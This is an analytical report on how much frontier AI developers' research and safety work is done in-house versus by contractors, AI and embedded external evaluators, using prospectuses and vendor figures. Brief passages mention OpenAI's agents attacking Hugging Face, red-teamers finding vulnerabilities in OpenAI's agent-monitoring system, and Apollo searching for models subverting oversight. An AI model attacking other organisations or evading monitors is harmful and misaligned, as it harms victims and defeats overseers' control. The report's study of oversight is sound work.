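In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy, taken from the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside measures of how well people and software oversee AI agents and of how the company allocates its computing.

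Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At this level, the second highest, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that more than 90% of the work, including this 26%, was at least at the next level down, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

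The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude-based evaluator then assigned the automation levels.

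A share of tasks can be very different from a share of labour. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks. If each of those would take a person one hour and each of the other 74 would take ten, Claude leads 3.4% of the work measured by human time. If Claude's tasks would take ten hours each and the others one hour, the figure is 77.8%. Neither percentage includes the time employees spend supervising.

Work that Claude "led" still involves human labour. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic's definition requires a person to supervise, correct and approve the work, but not to understand it. An hour of approval would look the same on a timesheet whether it involved careful checking or almost none.

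The index probably also captures little of contractors' work. Anthropic built it from internal records, which would contain little about freelancers working on a vendor's platform. If a vendor's contractors used AI to write most of their training examples, the index might not change. The 26% is therefore better read as a share of the company's own research work than as a share of all the work done for it.

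All of these figures are self-reported. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that developers have no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may not be reliable judges of AI-generated work. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor the metrics.

Readers outside Anthropic have little basis for converting its figures into hours of human work, even after an outside review. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations even for people who could see it.

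## Measuring who does the safety work

Before a developer can measure who does its safety work, it has to decide what counts as safety work. The category includes evaluation, red teaming, safeguards and alignment research, which tries to make models reliably do what people intend. Many tasks are easy to classify, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon (safety work) or making a training run cheaper (not safety work).

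Human feedback is harder to classify because a single rating can count as both development and safety work. For example, a data vendor's freelancer might compare two answers about medication and prefer the one that is more accurate and less likely to cause an overdose. Training on that rating makes the model both more useful and less harmful.

Some specialist work is also hard to classify as safety or development. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, agreed in November 2026 to work inside OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training runs for both debugging and alignment. The faults they find could make a model dangerous or only less capable.

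Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. A developer that labelled all its human feedback as safety work could appear to keep the two in balance even if most of the effort went into improving its product.

### Three rules for mixed work

A developer could classify each project by its main purpose. This is simple because a manager can usually say why the company started a project. But all of a project's hours would then go into one class, so rewording its description could move hundreds of thousands of hours from one class to another. A company that wants to look serious about safety has a reason to reword it.

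Another option is a fixed split, such as counting half the hours of every mixed project as safety work. This gives managers less room to choose, and results stay comparable from year to year if the split doesn't change. But the percentage is arbitrary, and would still be half if the vendor rewrote its instructions so that raters looked almost entirely for harmful answers.

The developer could also put these projects in a separate mixed class and publish its size. Readers could then calculate the in-house share twice, counting all of the mixed work as in-house and then none of it. But managers might put every doubtful project in the mixed class, which would make the range between the two figures too wide to be useful.

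The invented developer with 2,000 research employees shows how much the rule matters. Suppose 200 of those employees do safety work, totaling 360,000 hours a year. The 150 external evaluators work 270,000 hours, all on safety. If nobody else did any safety work, the in-house share would be 360,000 of 630,000 hours, or 57.1%.

The data vendors' contractors work another 3.6 million hours. Suppose they spend 0.42 million hours on data that serves only safety, such as examples of dangerous requests the model should refuse, and 0.6 million hours on ratings that serve safety and other purposes. If half of the mixed hours count as safety work, the vendors supply 0.72 million hours of it. The in-house share falls to 0.36 ÷ 1.35, or 26.7%.

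| Rule | Vendor hours counted as safety work | In-house share of safety work |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leave vendors out | 0 | 57.1% |
| Main purpose, if managers decide it is usefulness | 0.42 million | 34.3% |
| Fixed split, with half counted | 0.72 million | 26.7% |
| Main purpose, if managers decide it is safety | 1.02 million | 21.8% |
| Separate mixed class | 0.42 million, plus 0.6 million mixed | 21.8% to 34.3% |

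The employees do the same work in every row. Using a mixed class is the best of these rules for publication, because readers can see how much depends on the classification.

The share also depends on whether work is measured in hours or labour cost. At the prices used earlier for this developer, the 26.7% share of hours would be 48.8% of labour cost.

Even a well-defined in-house share for all safety work can be misleading. Suppose 50 of the 200 safety employees test models, and the other 150 build safeguards and research alignment. If the vendors do no testing, the in-house share of evaluation is 25%, while the in-house share of alignment research could be 100%.

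### Counting tests

Counting evaluations may be easier than counting hours. Developers often publish a new model with a system card, which describes the model and reports test results. Someone could go through the card and note whether the developer, an external evaluator or a government institute ran each test.

Suppose a card lists 40 tests, of which the developer ran 34, external evaluators ran four and a government institute ran two. By this count, the developer did 85% of the testing. If the developer had listed one of its tests separately for each of ten languages, its share would be 43 out of 49, or 88%, for the same work.

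A list of the organisations involved is even less informative. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. It said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as final release candidates. The list doesn't show how many tests each organisation ran or how long it had for them.

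Outside researchers get widely varying amounts of time and access. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months.

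If Apollo's team works full time, it will spend almost 30 times as many working days at OpenAI as the Hugging Face investigators did, but a count of assessments would include one for each team.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that external evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous. A count of evaluations can leave out many details of each one, as METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers (METR, 2026). METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results.

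A count of tests also doesn't measure how much they influence the decision to release a model. One outside finding could delay a release even though 50 routine tests might change nothing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines outside assessments as assessments that confirm or add evidence to claims about safety. An assessment that only confirms what the developer already believes is less likely to change its plans.

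In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey that Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. This single review challenged the section's whole argument. To assess its influence, a reader would need to know when Anthropic received the criticism and what it did differently afterwards.

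### Evaluations of social impact

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline on who publishes evaluations. It compares 186 reports that developers published with new models to 248 sources from after release, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. The researchers also interviewed ten people from model developers.

The researchers scored how much detail each source gave on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant the source reported no evaluation, and 3 meant it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the result in context. The developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

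The true gap is probably smaller. The researchers gave a developer's report a zero on each subject it omitted, but they found outside papers by searching for those subjects and kept only peer-reviewed ones. An outside paper was likely to say something substantial about the subject it was chosen for.

The finding about labour is the most relevant to measuring contractors' work. Only 8.06% of developers' reports included anything on data and moderation labour, and outsiders published almost nothing about it either. Outsiders can test a model for bias without the developer's help, but they can't learn from its answers how many people labelled its training data or which countries those people worked in. Reuel and colleagues conclude that outsiders need developers to disclose such facts.

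Developers also reported much less about environmental impacts after the third quarter of 2023. One interviewee said companies didn't want to look bad and so reported nothing. A count based on published reports would show this as a fall in evaluation, even if companies were still measuring the impacts privately.

The study can't be used to calculate what share of safety work is done in-house. It left out joint evaluations with METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. It also scored how detailed the reports were, but didn't assess whether the evaluations were sound or count the hours they took.

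### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier developer to give a team of external evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that month.

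Later that month both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. This promise is weaker because an auditor can be independent without having an employee's access.

The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it did not seek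 to approve the full text of reports and only redacted confidential information.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR employees with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public.

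OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators. The table covers its arrangements and two of Anthropic's.

| Evaluator and developer | Work | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
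| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert oversight | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment evaluations | Cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
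| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to the September pledge than anything OpenAI has announced. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI declined, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full, unredacted findings.

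Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of OpenAI's four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

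thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues that none of them covers the main job in the original pledge, which was to check whether the company follows its own safety practices. This is a fair criticism of the scope, although the four projects could still find serious problems.

Any measure of safety work has to put these arrangements in different classes. METR will set its own priorities within the training run OpenAI has selected, so its staff are external evaluators who work on OpenAI's premises. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns, but thezvi thinks its role looks much like contract work. If OpenAI's researchers decide what Goodfire examines, Goodfire's hours would count as in-house under a test based on who directs the work.

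### Independence and access

According to NPR, outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge and can think of new ways to probe a model. They also have less reason than the company's employees to worry about a delayed product or a manager's reaction. But independence doesn't guarantee careful work, as the 2026 failures at the evaluator Irregular showed.

Insiders know much more about the system. They can see how a training run went wrong, look up old decisions and ask a colleague what a strange result means. Von Arx argues that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material and so little time that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes their warning that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

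Embedding is meant to combine an outsider's independence with an insider's knowledge. Gyges argues that METR cannot do this at Anthropic because it is too small and too close to the people it examines, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges draws a comparison with accountants, whose rules generally bar them from auditing someone they have lived with or dated.

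METR's May review is evidence that these ties haven't prevented it from criticising Anthropic in public. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and no published term of these arrangements lets an evaluator stop a release. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its regulator.

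Payment by the developer can also weaken independence, since an evaluator that needs the next contract has a reason to soften its findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic is paying Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is another of Anthropic's evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it could still lose the partnership.

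Other evaluators refuse payment. Transluce is taking none for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations, but that companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR still depends on these companies, because it could not do the work if a company withdrew its access.

A developer's spending omits work that it does not pay for. If the invented developer's 150 evaluators took no money from it, the in-house share of its safety labour cost would rise from 48.8% to 62.5%. The developer would appear to rely less on outsiders when those outsiders were more independent of it. This is a strong reason to measure evaluation in hours and to record separately who pays for it.

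### Published figures on safety staff and computing

Public figures on safety staff are too sparse to calculate a real developer's in-house share of safety work. thezvi takes a total headcount of about 5,300 from Anthropic's prospectus, but he gives no figure for safety staff in his long commentary on it. For OpenAI, the only figure is the 77% rise in documented workweeks on safety and alignment, without the totals.

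The weakest figure is a claim from the film *The AI Doc*, repeated by Tom's Guide, that more than 20,000 people are working on artificial general intelligence while fewer than 200 focus specifically on AI safety. The second number depends on who counts as focused on safety. If only 4% of Anthropic's employees qualified, that company alone would have 212 such people, more than the film counts in total. The figure also can't be divided into employees and contractors.

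Spending commitments are also hard to compare. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. Either company could split the money in any proportion among wages, computing and outside fees. Adding the two amounts might also count some money twice, since Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work.

There is even less evidence on computing. METR dropped its planned check on how much computing Anthropic devotes to safety. Any such figure would depend heavily on how the computing is classified, because a single reinforcement learning run can teach a model both to write better code and to refuse dangerous requests. The developer's records would show how many chip-hours the run used, but someone would still have to decide how many to count as safety work.

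## Estimating the share from public evidence

Outsiders can't see a frontier developer's timesheets or vendor contracts. The best substitutes are the accounts companies publish when they sell shares, press reports about data vendors, job advertisements, professional profiles, and studies of what developers disclose. For most developers, these sources are not enough to set even loose limits on the in-house share.

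### Anthropic's prospectus

The most useful accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. That version had blanks in place of third-quarter revenue and a table of contractual obligations. An amendment on 2 November supplied most of the missing figures, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November.

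Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). As a listed company, Anthropic will have to publish quarterly results and audited annual accounts, which outsiders can use to update their current estimates. The results for the first nine months of 2026 are unaudited.

Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The total covers the whole company, including staff who do no development or safety work. Calculating the in-house share of that work would require the number of research staff and some measure of what contractors did. Neither figure appears to have become public through the prospectus, nor does the amount Anthropic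 spends on training data.

Personnel costs are the closest substitute. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* puts Anthropic's at $4.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and shares. The third-quarter cost was $1.711 billion, which TechRadar divides by 5,300 employees to get about $322,000 each.

That average is probably too low, because 5,300 is the headcount on the last day of the quarter. If the workforce grew at a constant rate from the end of 2024, it grew by about 8.6% a month, and the average headcount during the quarter was closer to 4,700. The cost per employee would then be about $364,000.

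#### Filed figures and press estimates

Anthropic reported its spending on computing and on serving customers, but not on research computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates the research figure by subtraction. The table lists the company's figures separately from the estimates.

| Item | Amount | Period in 2026 | Origin |
|---|---:|---|---|
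| Computing and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | First half | Filed |
| Serving customers | $2.38 billion | First half | Filed |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | First half | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | First half | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
| Computing and infrastructure | $18.81 billion | First nine months | Filed |
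| Personnel | $4.8 billion | First nine months | Filed |
| All operating costs | $34.50 billion | First nine months | Filed |

Subtracting the cost of serving customers and the highest plausible cost of free access from the $8.95 billion leaves an estimated $5.93 billion, or about 66% of the total. This calculation is reasonable, but it depends on how Anthropic's accountants divided the cost of machines that switch between serving customers and training models. Anthropic manages its computing as a single pool and does not disclose how it splits the cost.

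The $5.93 billion also includes all internal use of Claude. If a lawyer at Anthropic used Claude to review a contract, the cost would fall in the same category as a training run. The amount spent on research alone could therefore be lower.

Computing costs are also an unreliable guide to how much computing Anthropic used. The six- and nine-month totals imply that it spent about $9.86 billion on computing in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that $5 billion went on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its long-term contracts. Some of the increase therefore came from higher prices rather than more computing.

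#### How much could have gone to contractors?

The accounts do set an upper limit on what Anthropic spent on outside labour. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives the totals for operating costs and computing over the first nine months. Subtracting computing and personnel from operating costs leaves about $10.9 billion:

*$34.5 billion − $18.8 billion − $4.8 billion = $10.9 billion*

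At least $2 billion of this was a non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. The charge can't be part of personnel costs, because Anthropic recorded it in the third quarter, when personnel costs were only $1.711 billion. Removing it leaves $8.9 billion.

If Anthropic had spent all of that $8.9 billion on contractors, employees would have accounted for $4.8 billion of a $13.7 billion labour bill, or 35%. If it had spent almost nothing on contractors, their share would have been close to 100%. Based on public evidence, Anthropic's in-house share of labour cost was therefore between 35% and just under 100%.

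The true share is almost certainly well above 35%, because the $8.9 billion also covers office rent, legal fees, advertising and cloud companies' commissions for reselling Claude. Partner fees and marketing came to roughly $3.1 billion in the first half alone, based on the percentages Tom's Hardware gives. Subtracting that would raise the lower limit to about 45%. But some of the $3.1 billion may be marketing employees' pay or computing for free users, which the calculation has already subtracted, so 35% is the safer lower limit.

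Even 35% depends on personnel costs consisting only of employees' pay, and on Anthropic having recorded what it paid contractors as an operating cost in the same period. The restrictions on selling shares after the listing apply to some current and former consultants as well as employees, which suggests that Anthropic has paid some outsiders partly in shares. If it recorded those payments under personnel, employees' pay would be less than $4.8 billion.

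The range also covers the whole company's labour, whereas the in-house share should cover only development and safety work. If half of the personnel costs were for people who do that work, and the entire $8.9 billion had gone to contractors for it, the in-house share would be $2.4 billion out of $11.3 billion, or 21%. The lower limit falls further if fewer employees do the work, so setting a firm limit requires the number of research staff.

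#### Shares and the wage bill

Shares and options made up about $1.1 billion of Anthropic's $1.711 billion in personnel costs for the third quarter. Data vendors' contractors are unlikely to receive any. If Anthropic had also spent $500 million on contractors that quarter (a made-up figure), its in-house share of labour cost would have been 77% counting shares and options and 55% excluding them.

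The listing will distort the next set of accounts. Anthropic has promised employees shares whose cost it did not have to record until it sold stock to the public. If the offering had taken place on 30 June, the company would have recorded $2.9 billion for them at once, according to IBTimes UK. Adding that amount to the nine-month personnel costs would raise the lower limit from 35% to 46% with no increase in the work done.

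#### Where the computing takes place

The prospectus gives more detail on Anthropic's dependence on other companies' machines. Tom's Hardware totals the contracts that Anthropic names at $782 billion to $807 billion. Anthropic's own total in the November amendment was $895.4 billion, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion.

The $895.4 billion is promised over many years, and only $69.8 billion of it falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Comparing the full amount with a year's wages would overstate a year of spending on outside computing by a factor of almost 13.

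The total also does not show what share of Anthropic's computing takes place at external sites. Its leases with Broadcom, worth about $161.2 billion, are for equipment, and a company can lease equipment and still run it itself. An outsider would have to find out who operates each site before classifying the work done there.

Some suppliers, including Amazon and Google, are also shareholders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Amazon and Google each owned more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price, which valued the company's outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion. The 2023 US survey required majority ownership to count two companies as one, so with stakes of roughly a tenth, Amazon and Google remain outside suppliers under that rule.

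### Other developers' prospectuses

SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026. Its prospectus is of limited use for estimating how much of xAI's work is done in-house, because SpaceX's total headcount includes thousands of people who work on rockets and satellites rather than AI.

Public filings help to check Anthropic's computing costs. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, describes a contract in SpaceX's prospectus under which SpaceX supplies computing from two clusters of data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Anthropic's later filing gives about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity. An outsider who relied on SpaceX's prospectus would have found only 40% of that later figure.

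Bigger suppliers' accounts can be harder to use as a check. As capefearadvisors explains, Google's contract with Anthropic appears in Google's accounts only as part of a much larger total for all cloud customers. A reader can't extract one developer's share from that total.

SpaceX's data-centre spending includes machines that run Anthropic's work, so an analyst who attributed all of it to xAI would overestimate how much computing xAI used for its own models.

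The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, disclosed counts of their research staff, which Anthropic's total of 5,300 employees does not separate out. Zhipu had 883 employees in mid-2025, of whom 657 worked in R&D, according to its prospectus. MiniMax had 385 employees at the end of September 2025, about three-quarters of them in R&D.

Zhipu also reported that computing services took about 72% of its R&D spending in the first half of 2025. The remaining 28% covered everything else, including its own researchers' pay and other outside services. The in-house share of that spending was therefore at least 72% if rented computing counts as in-house, as it does under the OECD's rules, and at most 28% if it counts as external.

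These limits are for a real developer, but they mostly reflect the cost of renting computers. They can't show whether Zhipu's 657 researchers or a larger number of freelancers did most of the human work. They also describe the company as it was in 2025.

The ratio of research staff to all staff leaves out contractors, so it can't be used as an in-house share. At Zhipu, 657 of 883 employees were research staff, or 74%, and the ratio would have been the same if the company had also hired 2,000 contractors to grade answers.

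### What data vendors pay and earn

Data vendors' figures can show how much contract labour exists across the industry. According to press reports in July 2026, Mercor, a vendor that recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to produce training data, was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $1.5 billion a year if Mercor pays that amount every day, or about $1 billion if it pays it only on 250 working days.

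The average payment is about $133 per contractor per day. At an assumed $80 an hour, this would buy about an hour and 40 minutes of work a day. Together, the 30,000 contractors would supply about 18 million hours a year, or roughly 10,000 full-time equivalents. At $40 an hour, they would supply twice as much.

None of these totals can be assigned to one developer. Mercor sells to several competing AI companies, and its daily total does not show how much each bought. A contractor may work for two of those companies in the same week, or for a customer that trains no frontier models. Vendors may also use contractors for their own purposes, such as building tests they publish to attract customers.

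The effect on an estimate is large. If the invented developer whose employees cost $1.2 billion a year accounted for 10% of Mercor's payments, or $146 million, its in-house share of labour cost would be 89%, before counting any other vendor. If it accounted for half, the share would be 62%.

The payments to contractors are also less than what customers spend, because Mercor keeps part of the price. If it kept 30%, customers would have paid about $2.1 billion for work that earned contractors $1.46 billion. An analyst who compares a developer's wage bill with a vendor's payments to contractors should therefore expect the developer's accounts to show a larger amount for the contracted work than those payments.

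Even if Anthropic had been Mercor's only customer, and Mercor had paid contractors $4 million every day from January to September 2026, Anthropic's employees would have accounted for about 81% of the combined pay. For their share to fall to 35%, the lower limit from the accounts, outside labour would need to have cost about eight times as much as Mercor's entire payments. Anthropic could buy from many vendors, so a low share is still possible, but one near 35% is hard to believe.

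The figures for Mercor's main competitors can't simply be added to Mercor's payments to contractors, because they are older and measure revenue. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024 and that Scale AI had about $870 million. Revenue includes the vendor's profit and overheads, and Scale's also includes software sales and government work.

Reuters also reported, from unnamed sources, that Google spent about $150 million on Scale's services in 2024, or about 17% of Scale's revenue. This is one of the few public figures that connect a particular developer to a particular vendor. Because it covers only one vendor, calculating Google's in-house share would also require its payments to every other vendor and the cost of the employees who worked on its models.

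Even that figure soon went out of date. Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, and Google reportedly planned to stop using Scale because of the deal. Under the 2023 US survey's rule, Meta would have needed a majority stake to count Scale's research as its own, so with 49% it would have reported that research as a third party's work.

### Job advertisements and professional profiles

Job advertisements can show what work a company wants its own employees to do. For example, a developer that advertises for someone to manage data vendors probably buys a substantial amount of data. An advertisement for biosecurity testers suggests that the developer intends to do some of that testing itself.

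Counting job advertisements is much less useful. A developer might publish 300 advertisements and hire one person from each, while a vendor publishes 20 and hires 500 people from each. The developer would have 94% of the advertisements but only 3% of the new workers. Companies also leave advertisements up after filling a job, or keep them up permanently to collect applications.

A job advertisement is evidence that a company plans to hire, but it doesn't show how many people already work there or how long they stay. Vendors' advertisements often describe the customer only as a leading AI company, so even with a perfect count of vacancies, we couldn't tell which developer most of the contractors work for.

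Professional profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, are better for estimating what employees do. An analyst could take a random sample of people who list Anthropic as their employer and sort them by job title. If 40% to 60% (invented figures) appeared to do development or safety work, that would suggest about 2,100 to 3,200 of the 5,300 employees do. This is probably the most practical way to fill the largest gap in the prospectus.

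Job titles would cause many errors, because "member of technical staff" can mean someone who trains models or someone who maintains the payment system. Profiles also lag behind events. At a company that has grown by about 8.6% a month, a collection of profiles three months old would miss about 22% of the current workforce, even if every employee had a profile.

The bigger problem is that employees are easier to find than contractors. People want others to know that they have a permanent job at a frontier developer. Freelancers who grade answers for a few hours a week may not mention the work, and a confidentiality agreement may stop them from naming the customer. Agency workers may list the developer as their employer because they work in its office.

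Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees and 5,000 contractors, and a search finds 4,000 of the employees but only 1,000 of the contractors. The in-house share of workers would appear to be 80% instead of 50%. An analyst could use Anthropic's filed headcount to correct its employee count, but there is no equivalent total for its contractors.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if developers publicly described their data workers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how many of 100 kinds of information they disclose. The average score was about 41 in the December 2025 edition, compared with 58 in 2024. The researchers had revised their questions, so disclosure may have fallen less than the scores did.

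Several of the indicators concern data labour. They cover where a developer gets new human-made data, what instructions the workers receive, and their working conditions. Good answers, especially about the instructions, would help an outsider judge who directs the work.

But the index scores disclosure, not the amount of labour. A developer could name its vendors, publish its instructions and describe its minimum pay without revealing whether contractors worked 10,000 hours or 10 million. A developer that scored zero on all of these indicators might use no contractors or more than any other developer. The score can't be converted into an in-house share, and is mainly useful for showing which companies an outsider might learn something about.

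Openness may also be mistaken for dependence on contractors. A developer that names five vendors will seem to outsource more than one that names none. Reuel and colleagues found that few developers report anything on data labour, so most such comparisons would be between companies that disclose nothing about it.

### What each source can establish

Among the developers discussed here, public figures give a range for the in-house share of labour cost only for Anthropic. That range is too wide to be of much use, and it covers all of the company's staff, not just those working on AI development and safety. The sources do not support a range for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI, and none gives a range for the in-house share of work hours or of safety work at any developer.

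| Source | What it can limit | Likely bias | Range for a real developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prospectus | Employees' share of the company's labour cost | Makes the lower limit too low, because other costs include much more than contractors | 35% to just under 100%, for the whole company |
| SpaceX's prospectus | Part of Anthropic's rented computing | Too low after a later increase in the contract | None |
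| Zhipu's prospectus | Outside services as a share of R&D spending | Computing outweighs labour | At least 72% in-house if rented computing counts, and at most 28% if it does not |
| MiniMax's prospectus | The number of research employees | Omits contractors | None |
| Figures for Mercor, Surge and Scale | Contract labour bought by all of a vendor's customers | Too high for any one developer, but omits other vendors | None |
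| Job advertisements | The kinds of work a company plans to do with its own staff | Undercounts contractors when one advertisement recruits many people | None |
| Professional profiles | The mix of jobs among employees | Makes the in-house share too high, because contractors are harder to find | None |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Which facts about data labour a developer discloses | Can make open companies seem more dependent on vendors | None |

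## What is lost or counted twice when work is split

Even if every developer and supplier disclosed its full accounts, adding up their figures would not give a correct in-house share. When several organisations share a piece of work, a total can omit part of it, count part of it twice or misclassify it. These errors are called accounting gaps here.

### Subcontracting

Suppose a developer pays a data vendor $100 million for human ratings, and the vendor pays a second firm $60 million to do part of the job. The table shows two ways of adding up the same work.

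| Firm | Gross figure | Value of the work it performs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Developer | $100 million paid | $0 |
| Vendor | $100 million received | $40 million |
| Second firm | $60 million received | $60 million |
| Total | $260 million | $100 million |

The gross figures total $260 million because they include the second firm's work three times and the vendor's own work twice. The last column follows the OECD's approach, in which each firm reports only the research it performs. The vendor's $40 million is the part of the price it keeps, so it includes profit and overheads as well as labour.

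Counting only the work each firm does itself gives the right total if every firm reports. If the second firm is too small for the survey or in a country it doesn't cover, the total leaves out that firm's $60 million and falls to $40 million.

Either mistake would distort the in-house share. If the developer also spent $300 million on its own staff, the correct share would be 75% ($300 million of $400 million). Leaving out the second firm's work would raise the apparent share to 88%, while adding the two suppliers' revenues together would lower it to 65%.

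The developer can avoid both errors by starting from its own payment. The $100 million it pays the vendor already includes the second firm's $60 million fee, so the developer should record the fee as part of that total. Hours are harder to work out, because $60 million buys 3 million hours of work at $20 an hour but only 1 million at $60. The vendor would have to get the hours from the second firm.

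### Labour hidden in datasets and model outputs

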